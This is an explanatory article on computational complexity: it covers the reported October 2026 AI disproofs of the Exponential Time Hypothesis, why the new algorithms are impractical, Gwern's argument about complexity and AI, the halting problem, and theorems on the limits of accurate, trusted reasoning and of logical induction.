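Nobody has proved that well-designed hash functions lack a shortcut, and the same is true of most problems that computer scientists regard as hard. The most studied of these is satisfiability, which asks whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. For more than 25 years, researchers relied on a precise conjecture about how long solving this problem must take. In October 2026, two companies announced that AI models had disproved it. If they are right, the supposed limit applied only to the methods people had thought of, not to every possible mind, although the improvement in speed is far too small to help solve actual formulas.

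### What 3-SAT asks

In 3-SAT, the best-known form of the problem, every variable is either true or false. Each condition, or clause, joins at most three variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(*a* ∨ *b* ∨ ¬*c*) ∧ (*a* ∨ ¬*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* ∨ ¬*c*)

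The clause (*a* ∨ *b* ∨ ¬*c*) fails only when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, so it excludes one of the eight possible settings. Each of the other clauses excludes one more. Four settings remain, so the formula is satisfiable. In all four, *c* is true exactly when *a* and *b* differ, so the formula expresses XOR, an operation that hash functions use. Four more clauses could exclude the remaining settings and make the formula unsatisfiable.

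Eight settings take a few seconds to check by hand. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings.

3-SAT belongs to NP, because anyone can quickly check a proposed setting of the variables against every clause. Nobody knows whether it also belongs to P, the class of problems that a fast program can solve. According to *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes*, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that for every problem in NP, a fast program can translate each instance into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer.

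For example, suppose a school has three slots for its exams. One variable stands for "maths is in slot 1", another for "maths is in slot 2", and so on. A clause requires maths to be in slot 1, 2 or 3. If some pupil takes both maths and physics, further clauses forbid putting both exams in the same slot. Any setting of the variables that satisfies the whole formula gives a workable timetable.

A fast program for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and P would equal NP. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that no such program exists, but decades of work have produced neither a proof nor agreement on where to start one. Nobody has even shown that 3-SAT takes an ordinary computer with plenty of memory much longer than reading the formula.

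### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show how hard 3-SAT is. It would rule out running times such as *n*⁵, where *n* is the number of variables, but it would allow 2^√*n*. For 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every setting.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH):

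There is a constant *ε* > 0 such that no program solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in 2^(*εn*) steps.

Programs had long been faster than trying every setting. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) gives the record in August 2026 as roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386*n*). For 100 variables, ignoring smaller factors, this is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting. If ETH is true, better programs could still lower the 0.386, but not below some fixed number above zero.

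This precision made ETH useful for studying other problems. One is finding a round trip that visits every junction exactly once in a road network without bridges or tunnels. A known translation turns a 3-SAT formula with *s* variables and clauses in total into a network of about *s*² junctions, which has such a trip exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A program that handled *N* junctions in far fewer than 2^√*N* steps would therefore handle the formula in far fewer than 2^*s*. ETH rules that out, so it also rules out the fast program for road networks. Algorithms for the road problem already ran in about 2^√*N* steps, up to a constant in the exponent, so their designers had a good reason to stop looking for anything much better.

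The argument has a gap, because ETH is stated only in terms of the number of variables, and a formula with *n* variables can have around *n*³ clauses. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane closed this gap with sparsification, which splits a formula into a manageable number of formulas with few clauses each.

Anthropic says more than 800 papers rest on arguments like this, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

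### The announcements of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved ETH, and published a preprint titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company dates the proof to 16 October and says it checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument. A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its own model had found a disproof, also on 16 October and with a Lean version. Its paper is titled *A 2^(o(n)) time algorithm for 3-SAT*.

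Both companies claim an algorithm that counts the satisfying settings of a formula, which also answers whether there are any. It works for clauses of any fixed length, and its running time is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O(…) stands for "at most some constant times". As *n* grows, √log *n* outgrows log log *n*, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*. Whatever *ε* someone picks, the running time eventually drops below 2^(*εn*), and this is exactly what ETH says cannot happen.

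OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an independent review. The three wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification, and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Even OpenAI's own advisory panel on mathematics criticized the arrangement. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel advised AI companies against giving chosen individuals early access to results, because this risks unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection.

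The Lean check makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, it covers a slightly weaker running-time bound than OpenAI's paper does, but that bound still refutes ETH. Human readers still have to confirm that the formal statement, including its definition of running time, matches the announced result.

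Specialists differ in how they describe the result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, write that ETH is false. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, say the claim is under independent review and do not assess whether the proof is correct. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still qualified the result in November with "if the reported bounds hold". Two separate proofs and two Lean checks are strong evidence, but the independent reviewers have not announced a verdict, so "reportedly disproved" is the right wording for now.

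The reviewers described their first reactions in an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*. Paturi was surprised and said that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less cheerful, as he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof and whose hand he could shake.

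### How the algorithm works

Counting the solutions of a formula would be much easier if the formula fell apart into separate pieces. With 100 variables in two independent groups of 50, a program could count the solutions of each group and multiply the two numbers. That takes about 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't fall apart, because their clauses connect the variables too thoroughly. One version of OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by studying a family of altered formulas that do, in steps that Dias and Lima explain with school algebra:

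1. For each setting of the variables, give every clause a score of 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and multiply the scores. The product is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products over all settings is the number of solutions.
2. Add a dial *T*. In some clauses, replace a variable by a blend of two variables whose proportions depend on *T*. At *T* = 0 the blend is the original variable.
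3. Find positions of the dial at which the blends cut enough connections for the formula to fall apart into groups, and compute the sum there group by group.
4. The sum is a polynomial in *T*, so enough information at those positions determines the whole curve. Read off its value at *T* = 0.

Dias and Lima's example has three variables and the clauses "*x* or *y*" and "*y* or *z*". Five of the eight settings are solutions. The clauses share the variable *y*, so Dias and Lima replace *y* in the second clause with (1 − *T*)*y* + *Tz*. The sum over all settings is then 5 − 2*T*, a straight line with slope −2. At *T* = 1 the second clause is "*z* or *z*", which shares no variables with the first. Three settings of *x* and *y* satisfy the first clause and one setting of *z* satisfies the second, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the correct count.

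Real formulas are too interconnected for any position of the dial to cut every connection. The algorithm therefore records a few summaries for each group, such as how many of its variables are true, and tries every combination of summary values. At each position, it also needs the slope of the curve, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These take a lot of computation, because the formula splits into separate groups only at the exact position and not slightly to either side. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries means computing more of these slopes. The hard part of the proof is designing the algorithm so that the total computation stays well below 2ⁿ steps.

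Anthropic's algorithm uses tensor networks instead, as does an appendix of OpenAI's paper that proves a somewhat better bound than the dial method. A tensor network is a set of tables of numbers joined by lines, where neighbouring tables must agree about the bits on the line between them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, describes the recursion. The algorithm rewrites the agreement conditions as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which takes little computation when computed in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

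Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables, *K*, and divides the exponent by √2. Squaring *K* doubles log *K*, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log *K*, which produces the square root in the running time. Progress is slow because the algorithm has to square the number of tables twice to halve the exponent.

Other researchers have extended the method. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) applies tensor networks to conditions that each involve up to *n*^0.9 variables instead of three, as long as the number of conditions stays proportional to *n*.

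### The size at which the algorithm would help

If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71*n* for a million variables. For 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it would be about 0.38*n*, about the same as the old record of 0.386*n*.

The hidden constant is probably not 1, and OpenAI's paper doesn't give it. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound beats trying every setting only above about 10³² variables if the constant is 2, about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3, and about 10³⁵¹⁷ if it is 10. They also trace the actual constants through OpenAI's tensor-network proof. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

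Majdoddin did a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm, but compared it with the best earlier methods rather than with trying every setting. Even after he made several improvements, the proved bound for general 3-SAT is better than those methods' bounds only from about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. These are estimates of what the proof guarantees, and specialists have not yet checked them, but Dias and Lima's separate result for OpenAI's algorithm is comparably extreme.

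Majdoddin argues that even a cleverer programmer or AI could not make Anthropic's recursion practical by improving its constants, and that a usable algorithm would need a different idea. He proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes this recursion can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, at least in his simplified model of the computation they require.

### What fell and what did not

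P versus NP is still open. The new running time grows far faster than any fixed power of *n*, so it doesn't put 3-SAT in P, but it also doesn't rule out another program that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The new algorithms are also consistent with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It concerns formulas of total length *L* with clauses of any size. According to SH, for every *ε* > 0, no program solves all such formulas in 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) steps. An exponent of *L*^0.99 would refute it, but an exponent of *L*/log *L* would not. For long enough formulas, the new algorithms reduce the exponent by more than any constant factor, which contradicts ETH, but by less than any fixed power of *L*, as SH requires.

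Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, show that SH can replace ETH for most purposes. They prove that SH is equivalent to a weakened ETH, which rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps, and they use it to re-prove many old results with slightly weaker bounds. For the round trip through *N* junctions, researchers can no longer rule out every algorithm that takes well below 2^√*N* steps, but under SH they can still rule out one that takes 2^(*N*^0.49). So most of the 800 papers need a slightly different assumption and exponents, and very few become worthless.

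Some finer distinctions do disappear. Suppose *k* rows contain *k* people each, and the task is to choose one person from each row so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. There are *k*^*k* ways to choose, or 10²⁰⁰ for *k* = 100. ETH implied that no program could do dramatically better. SH would allow a program that takes around 2^*k* steps, or about 10³⁰ for the same *k*. Stefan Szeider has proposed directly assuming that this problem is hard. Molter instead recovers several of the lost results from an assumption about finding *k* people in a large crowd who all know one another. Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker conjectures to use if SH fails too.

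Passwords and digital signatures are in no new danger. Each bit operation in a hash function can be written as a few clauses, as XOR was in the four-clause formula, so finding a message with a given hash becomes one large formula, with roughly 100,000 variables for SHA-256. Almost all of those variables are intermediate results determined by the message bits, so guessing a 256-bit message takes at most 2²⁵⁶ trials. The new algorithm's bound depends on all 100,000 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, it is about 2^72,000 steps, far more than guessing needs.

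Impagliazzo likewise told AFP that the result doesn't threaten computer security. In the French version of the interview, Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA*, he adds that later work building on it might force people to strengthen encryption and might make data encrypted years ago readable.

A claim that no mind could do something may be proven or only conjectured. The theorem about black-box search applies to every agent that has only the black box. ETH would also have applied to every agent if it had been true, but it was unproven. The evidence for it was that capable people had looked for faster algorithms for decades without finding one fast enough to refute it. Their failure could have reflected their own limits as well as the difficulty of the problem, so it was weaker evidence about what a different kind of searcher could find.

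The beliefs that P differs from NP and that SHA-256 has no shortcut rest on the same kind of evidence as ETH did, so a modest loss of confidence in them is reasonable. The loss should be no more than modest because ETH was a precise claim about a growth rate, and a tiny saving on enormous inputs was enough to refute it. Refuting the belief that P differs from NP would require reducing the exponential to a fixed power of *n*, and a practical attack on SHA-256 would have to help at one particular, quite small size.

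### Hard formulas and easy ones

ETH, SH and NP-completeness all concern the worst case. Companies that design computer chips nevertheless solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables every day. They use programs called SAT solvers to check, for example, that two versions of a circuit always give the same output.

A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what must follow. In the four-clause formula, if *a* and *b* are false, the clause (*a* ∨ *b* ∨ ¬*c*) forces *c* to be false. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver works out which guesses led to the contradiction, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes some of its guesses. A single new clause can exclude a huge number of settings. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that nobody can colour the whole numbers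 from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving the same colour to three numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

Solvers do well on such formulas because the formulas have structure. A circuit consists of modules that interact through a few wires, so a contradiction usually involves only a few variables. Random formulas lack this structure. A formula made of random three-variable clauses almost always has a solution when it has fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost never when it has more. Near that ratio, solvers struggle to prove that a formula with even a thousand variables has no solution.

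Solvers can also fail on problems that are easy for people. If 21 pigeons are put in 20 holes, some hole must contain at least two. A formula stating that every pigeon can have its own hole has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A standard solver's list of learned clauses amounts to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution, and Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeon fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. The exponential time here comes from the solver's method, and a solver that can count avoids it.

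A famous worst-case result about protein folding hardly mattered. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A chain of 100 amino acids has perhaps 3¹⁹⁸ conceivable shapes, if each of its 198 main angles can take three values. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, in an idealised model where the chain lies on a cubic grid and the best fold brings as many water-repelling units as possible next to one another. Their proof did not rule out an AI that predicts protein structures reliably.

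In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted most of the structures in a blind international test about as accurately as laboratory measurements, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. This didn't require solving an NP-hard problem, because the theorem covers every possible chain and natural proteins are a very unusual selection of them. Evolution mostly discards chains that don't fold quickly and dependably. A chain whose best fold was hard to find would probably get stuck in some other shape, since molecules are no better than computers at exhaustive search.

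AlphaFold also uses information that the idealised problem leaves out. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. Two amino acids that tend to change together across species are often in contact in the folded protein. The system is less reliable where this information is scarce, for instance on proteins with few known relatives or on flexible parts that have no single shape.

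### Gwern's argument that complexity rarely matters

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen generalises from cases like these in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He is responding to the argument that an AI would have only a small advantage over humans because it would run into the same intractable problems. He thinks this argument requires too many things to be true at once. The problem must be provably hard, but often people only believe that it is. The instances that come up must be among the hardest. An exact answer must be necessary, but a delivery company can use a route 1% longer than the shortest. There must be no way to restate or avoid the problem. Small advantages must also have only small effects, but a slightly better chess player wins most of the games, and a gain can compound when its owner reinvests it.

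Protein folding fits this argument closely, since AlphaFold worked on favourable instances and didn't need exact answers. The reported refutation of ETH supports the point about proof only in principle, because the algorithms behind it would give no agent an advantage on problems of any size that could occur.

The argument is weaker for problems that are hard on typical inputs. Recovering a random string from its hash appears to be one of them, and a nearly correct string is useless there, so an agent could not rely on typical inputs being easy or on approximate answers. It is not known whether NP-complete problems are also hard on typical inputs, and Quanta Magazine lists how often hard problems are hard among the fundamental questions that complexity theorists are trying to answer. Miklós Ajtai gave a partial answer for some lattice problems in 1996, when he proved that a program that solves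 random instances of one lattice problem could be used to solve every instance of certain others. If those others have any hard instances, the random instances are hard too.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help, either. Suppose every clause contains three different variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of them on average, since each clause fails for only one of the eight possible settings of its variables. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. This too is a worst-case result, so a good program may do much better on the formulas people actually have.

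How widely Gwern's argument applies depends largely on where the instances come from. Evolution selected proteins that fold easily, and engineers design chips in modules partly because they have to understand and test them. Cryptographers, however, look for problems whose typical instances nobody can solve, and use them to protect bank transfers and private messages. If the conjectures are true, complexity does limit what an agent can get there by computation alone, and a more capable agent would have to find a way around the problem instead. Elsewhere, Gwern is probably right that complexity theory sets no useful limit on how far an AI could surpass people. Such an AI could still be very far from perfect, because an agent can beat every human at planning delivery routes without being able to find the shortest route for every possible map.

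## Predicting what a program will do

The difficulty of reversing a hash or solving satisfiability rests on conjectures, but a short proof shows that no tool can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem, and it rules out an all-purpose tool for diagnosing frozen windows. Alan Turing published essentially this result in the 1930s, although the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

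### A program that does the opposite

Programs are text, so one program can read another. A word counter can even count the words in its own code. Suppose someone has written a tool called HALTS. Given the text of a program and an input, it always works out, after some finite time, whether the program stops on that input. Now write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program *P* and does this:

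1. Use HALTS to find out whether *P* stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "it stops", go round in a loop forever.
3. If the answer is "it runs forever", stop.

When CONTRARY runs on its own text, HALTS has to predict whether that same run will stop. If HALTS outputs "it stops", CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS outputs "it runs forever", CONTRARY stops. HALTS is wrong in both cases, but it was assumed to be always right, so no such tool can exist.

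The proof doesn't depend on how HALTS works, so it also applies to a tool written by a superintelligence. Like the related argument that flips a predictor's guesses, it shows only that no tool can be right in every case. A tool can still be right in some cases, since even a machine that always prints the same answer is right about some programs.

If a program eventually stops, anyone can find that out by running it and waiting, but no amount of waiting shows that a program will never stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true, so HALTS would settle the conjecture without any built-in number theory.

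Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly answer a given question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "fire". From any program *P*, we can make a new program that runs *P* with its printing switched off and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" if and only if *P* stops, so a tool that always answered the "fire" question correctly would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "fire", which is easy to check.

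### Stopping within a time limit

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* possible states. If it gets no outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. So in principle a second machine could run a copy of the first and count its steps. If the copy is still running after 2^*m* steps, the first machine will never stop. Even for a million bits, 2^*m* has about 300,000 digits. The second machine also needs more memory than the first, because it has to hold both the copy and the count.

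An embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it reasons about, needs to know whether a program will finish in time and has little use for knowing whether it will run forever. The agent can always find out whether a program stops within *t* steps by running it for *t* steps, but no method is much faster in general.

To see why, suppose that a checker always answers correctly in well under *t* steps. A timed version of CONTRARY could use the checker to find out whether it will itself stop within *t* steps, then stop immediately if the answer is "no" and loop forever if it is "yes". Either answer would be false, because a "no" would arrive early enough for the program to stop within *t* steps, and after a "yes" the program would never stop. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take nearly *t* steps on this program, leaving too few for the program to read the answer and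 stop.

A computer that does a billion steps a second does about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. No checker running on a similar computer can tell within a week, for every program, whether that program will finish within the year. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result behind this limit in 1965, whereas ETH and the belief that P differs from NP remain unproven.

Many programs do have shortcuts. One that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* takes about *n* steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer in three. Nobody knows a shortcut for a program that hashes a string, hashes the result, and repeats this a billion times. Sharing the work among many computers doesn't help, because computing each hash requires the previous one. It is only an assumption that no shortcut exists, but a beginner could write this program in five minutes, whereas the timed CONTRARY is contrived.

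### Predicting oneself or an equal

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. One of its modules predicts the choice a second in advance, and the rest of the robot reads the prediction and takes the other door. The module is always wrong, and a faster processor wouldn't help, because the error comes from the robot's reaction to the prediction.

A robot that ignores the announcement avoids this trap, but predicting its own decision still takes time. If the robot needs *t* steps to decide and there is no shortcut, the prediction also takes about *t* steps, so it is ready no sooner than the decision. Such a robot learns what it will do by deciding, as people mostly do.

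Two equally powerful programs can't both predict each other by simulation. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A program could win every round by running a complete copy of its opponent before choosing. But this takes more steps than the opponent takes, and two programs can't each take more steps than the other. A program with much more computing time than its opponent can do this, unless the opponent chooses by tossing a real coin. Then the stronger program wins only half the rounds on average. Exact copies can predict each other much more easily. If two copies of a program involve no chance and receive the same input, either can predict the other by deciding what to do itself.

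Brcic and Yampolskiy describe David Wolpert's work on devices that belong to the physical universe they predict. He found limits on what any such device can predict, observe or control, including limits on how far two devices can control each other. Later researchers built on his work and concluded that nothing inside the universe can model it completely. Many partial predictions are still possible. For example, someone who can't foresee a chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat her.

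### Programs that people can check

The halting theorem is compatible with tools that work on many programs, because such tools may return no answer for others. One of them, T2, can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

Programmers can also write programs in a form that makes them easy to check. If the number of times each loop will run is fixed before the loop starts, the program is bound to stop. But a language in which every program stops can't express everything that computers can do. For instance, nobody can write an interpreter for such a language in the language itself.

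Another method is to write a program and its proof together. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the computer-checked proof has about 200,000. The team had to assume that the hardware works correctly.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that only narrow AI can be certified as permanently safe. It accepts that a general system can be checked at a fixed moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend that check to cover the changes the system makes to itself. Its definition of a general system includes unrestricted self-improvement. A designer could perhaps avoid the result by allowing only changes that can be checked, but the system would then not count as general under that definition.

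### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Definitions matter even more in a theorem by two computer scientists, Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain by outputting "don't know". They define three properties:

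- An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A *trusted* system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The paper proves that no system has all three properties. It first appeared in September 2025 as *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, which used "safe" for what is now called "accurate" and "AGI" for what is now called "human-level reasoning". The new names are better, since few people would call a system safe merely because it makes no false statements.

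One of their constructed problems resembles CONTRARY. Let *A* be an accurate AI system that checks whether programs always stop. The "Gödel program" runs *A* on the Gödel program's own text. It loops forever if *A* outputs "always stops" and stops after any other output.

*A* can't output "always stops", because giving that answer would make it false. The answer "doesn't always stop" would be false too, since the program stops after that output. So *A* has to abstain, and the program then stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that the program stops. They have solved in a minute a problem that *A* can never solve, so *A* lacks human-level reasoning.

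This version assumes that *A* always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof removes both assumptions by having the Gödel program read a record of a run of *A* instead of running *A*. The Gödel program receives a program *P* and a supposed record of *A* examining *P*. It checks that *A* could have taken every step in the record and that the record ends in the verdict "always stops". If so, it runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns something different from *P*'s result. Otherwise it returns 0.

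If *A* is accurate, any *P* with a valid record of this kind always stops, so the Gödel program always stops too. But if there were a valid record in which *A* concludes that the Gödel program always stops, running the program on itself and that record would have to produce a result different from its own result, which is impossible. So no such record exists, and *A* cannot reach the right verdict, even by a lucky random choice.

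Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through enormous networks, and for checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. They also prove a timed version of the theorem, in which, for any *t*, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within *t* steps, but *A* must abstain on that program if *A* runs for much less than *t* steps. Teaching *A* the missing answer does not avoid the theorem, because it produces a new system with its own Gödel program.

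### How much the definitions contribute

The human's proof assumes that *A* is accurate. Without that assumption, she knows only that the program stops if *A* is accurate, and *A* may be able to prove that too. Her advantage is that she may assume *A* is accurate and so conclude that the program stops. A second AI system that made the same assumption could solve the problem just as quickly, so the theorem is about the difference between a reasoner and an outsider who trusts it.

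If *A* eventually finds every proof that follows from its principles, her grounds for trusting it must also go beyond those principles. Otherwise, the principles would be enough to prove *A*'s accuracy, and *A* would find this proof, conclude that the Gödel program stops, and be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on tests alone, but if the tests missed an error, her apparent proof proves nothing.

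A system that misses even one problem does not meet the definition of human-level reasoning. Probably no individual human would meet it either, because every mathematician has colleagues who can prove things she can't. The definition is closer to perfect intelligence than to general intelligence, since a generally intelligent system can fail at some problems. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result covers the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

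Accuracy is also strict, since it doesn't permit even one error in a billion. A further theorem relaxes it to a form of calibration, which requires that if a system *A* outputs "halts" with probability *p*, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of *p*. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs *A* on the program's own text many times to estimate how often *A* outputs "halts". The program loops forever if the estimate is more than half and halts if it is less. Any system that always finishes and is calibrated in this sense has to abstain on this program, which then halts with a probability of at least 99%.

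"Probability" here means the chance due to the program's own random choices. An ordinary program makes none, so its chance of halting is either 0 or 1. A system that outputs "halts" half the time because it can't tell is always more than 0.25 away from the truth. Under this definition, a system can express uncertainty about an ordinary program only by abstaining.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

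Some have argued that humans escape such limits. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". The system can't prove this sentence, because it would then be proving something false, so the sentence is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans can see that such sentences are true and therefore can't be machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument in a 1989 book.

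The core objection, as Panigrahy and Sharan summarise it, is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's sentence is true only if the system is consistent. People can often tell whether a simple system is consistent, but a machine that reproduced all of human mathematics would be too complicated for anyone to just see that it never contradicted itself. People would then know only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, which the machine can prove too.

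The same construction applies to people. Suppose Alice never asserts anything false, and a program waits for her verdict on whether it will stop. If she types "it stops" before midnight, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops at midnight. Alice can't type that answer without making it false. Her friend Bob, who trusts her, can confidently tell everyone that the program will stop. Alice may know this too once she has decided to keep quiet, but she still can't correctly type it to the program before midnight.

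This example applies to any consistent reasoner whose answer the program can wait for, whether or not the reasoner's brain works like a computer. There is a similar program that Bob can't predict correctly. So although one reasoner can often answer a question that another can't, the argument of Lucas and Penrose doesn't show that humans are exempt from this limit. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans differ from every possible AI in this respect. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which derives limits on the scientific truths that AI systems can prove, likewise describes AI systems as limited in ways similar to humans.

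### Probabilities in place of answers

An agent that can't compute an answer in time can still estimate how likely each answer is. Someone without a computer, for example, would reasonably put the chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 at 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, and so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the theory, a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

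Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements. The traders are all the fast programs that could bet against the prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

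Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem prover had confirmed the statement, make 50 cents on each further share. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the price has to rise.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "*X* or *Y*" has a proof but neither *X* nor *Y* does, and that a share in either statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. If shares in *X* cost 20 cents and shares in *Y* cost 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10, because at least one of the statements is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction counts such gains because it aims to estimate whether a statement is true, and a market that paid out only on proof would instead estimate whether it is provable.

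Garrabrant and colleagues consider an endless list of statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7," where n grows so fast that the reasoner has to set a price for each statement long before anyone could compute the digit. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in every statement, collecting 15 cents each time and paying out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. If the price stayed near 5 cents, buying would be equally profitable. So the price has to approach 10 cents. If 7s were more common at, say, every third position on the list, a trader could exploit that too, and the prices would come to reflect it.

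This works only if the digits are pseudorandom, meaning they follow fixed rules but show no pattern that such traders could exploit. Nobody has proved this for π. The 10% probability is also temporary, because the price eventually moves to 0 or 1 once the theorem prover settles the digit.

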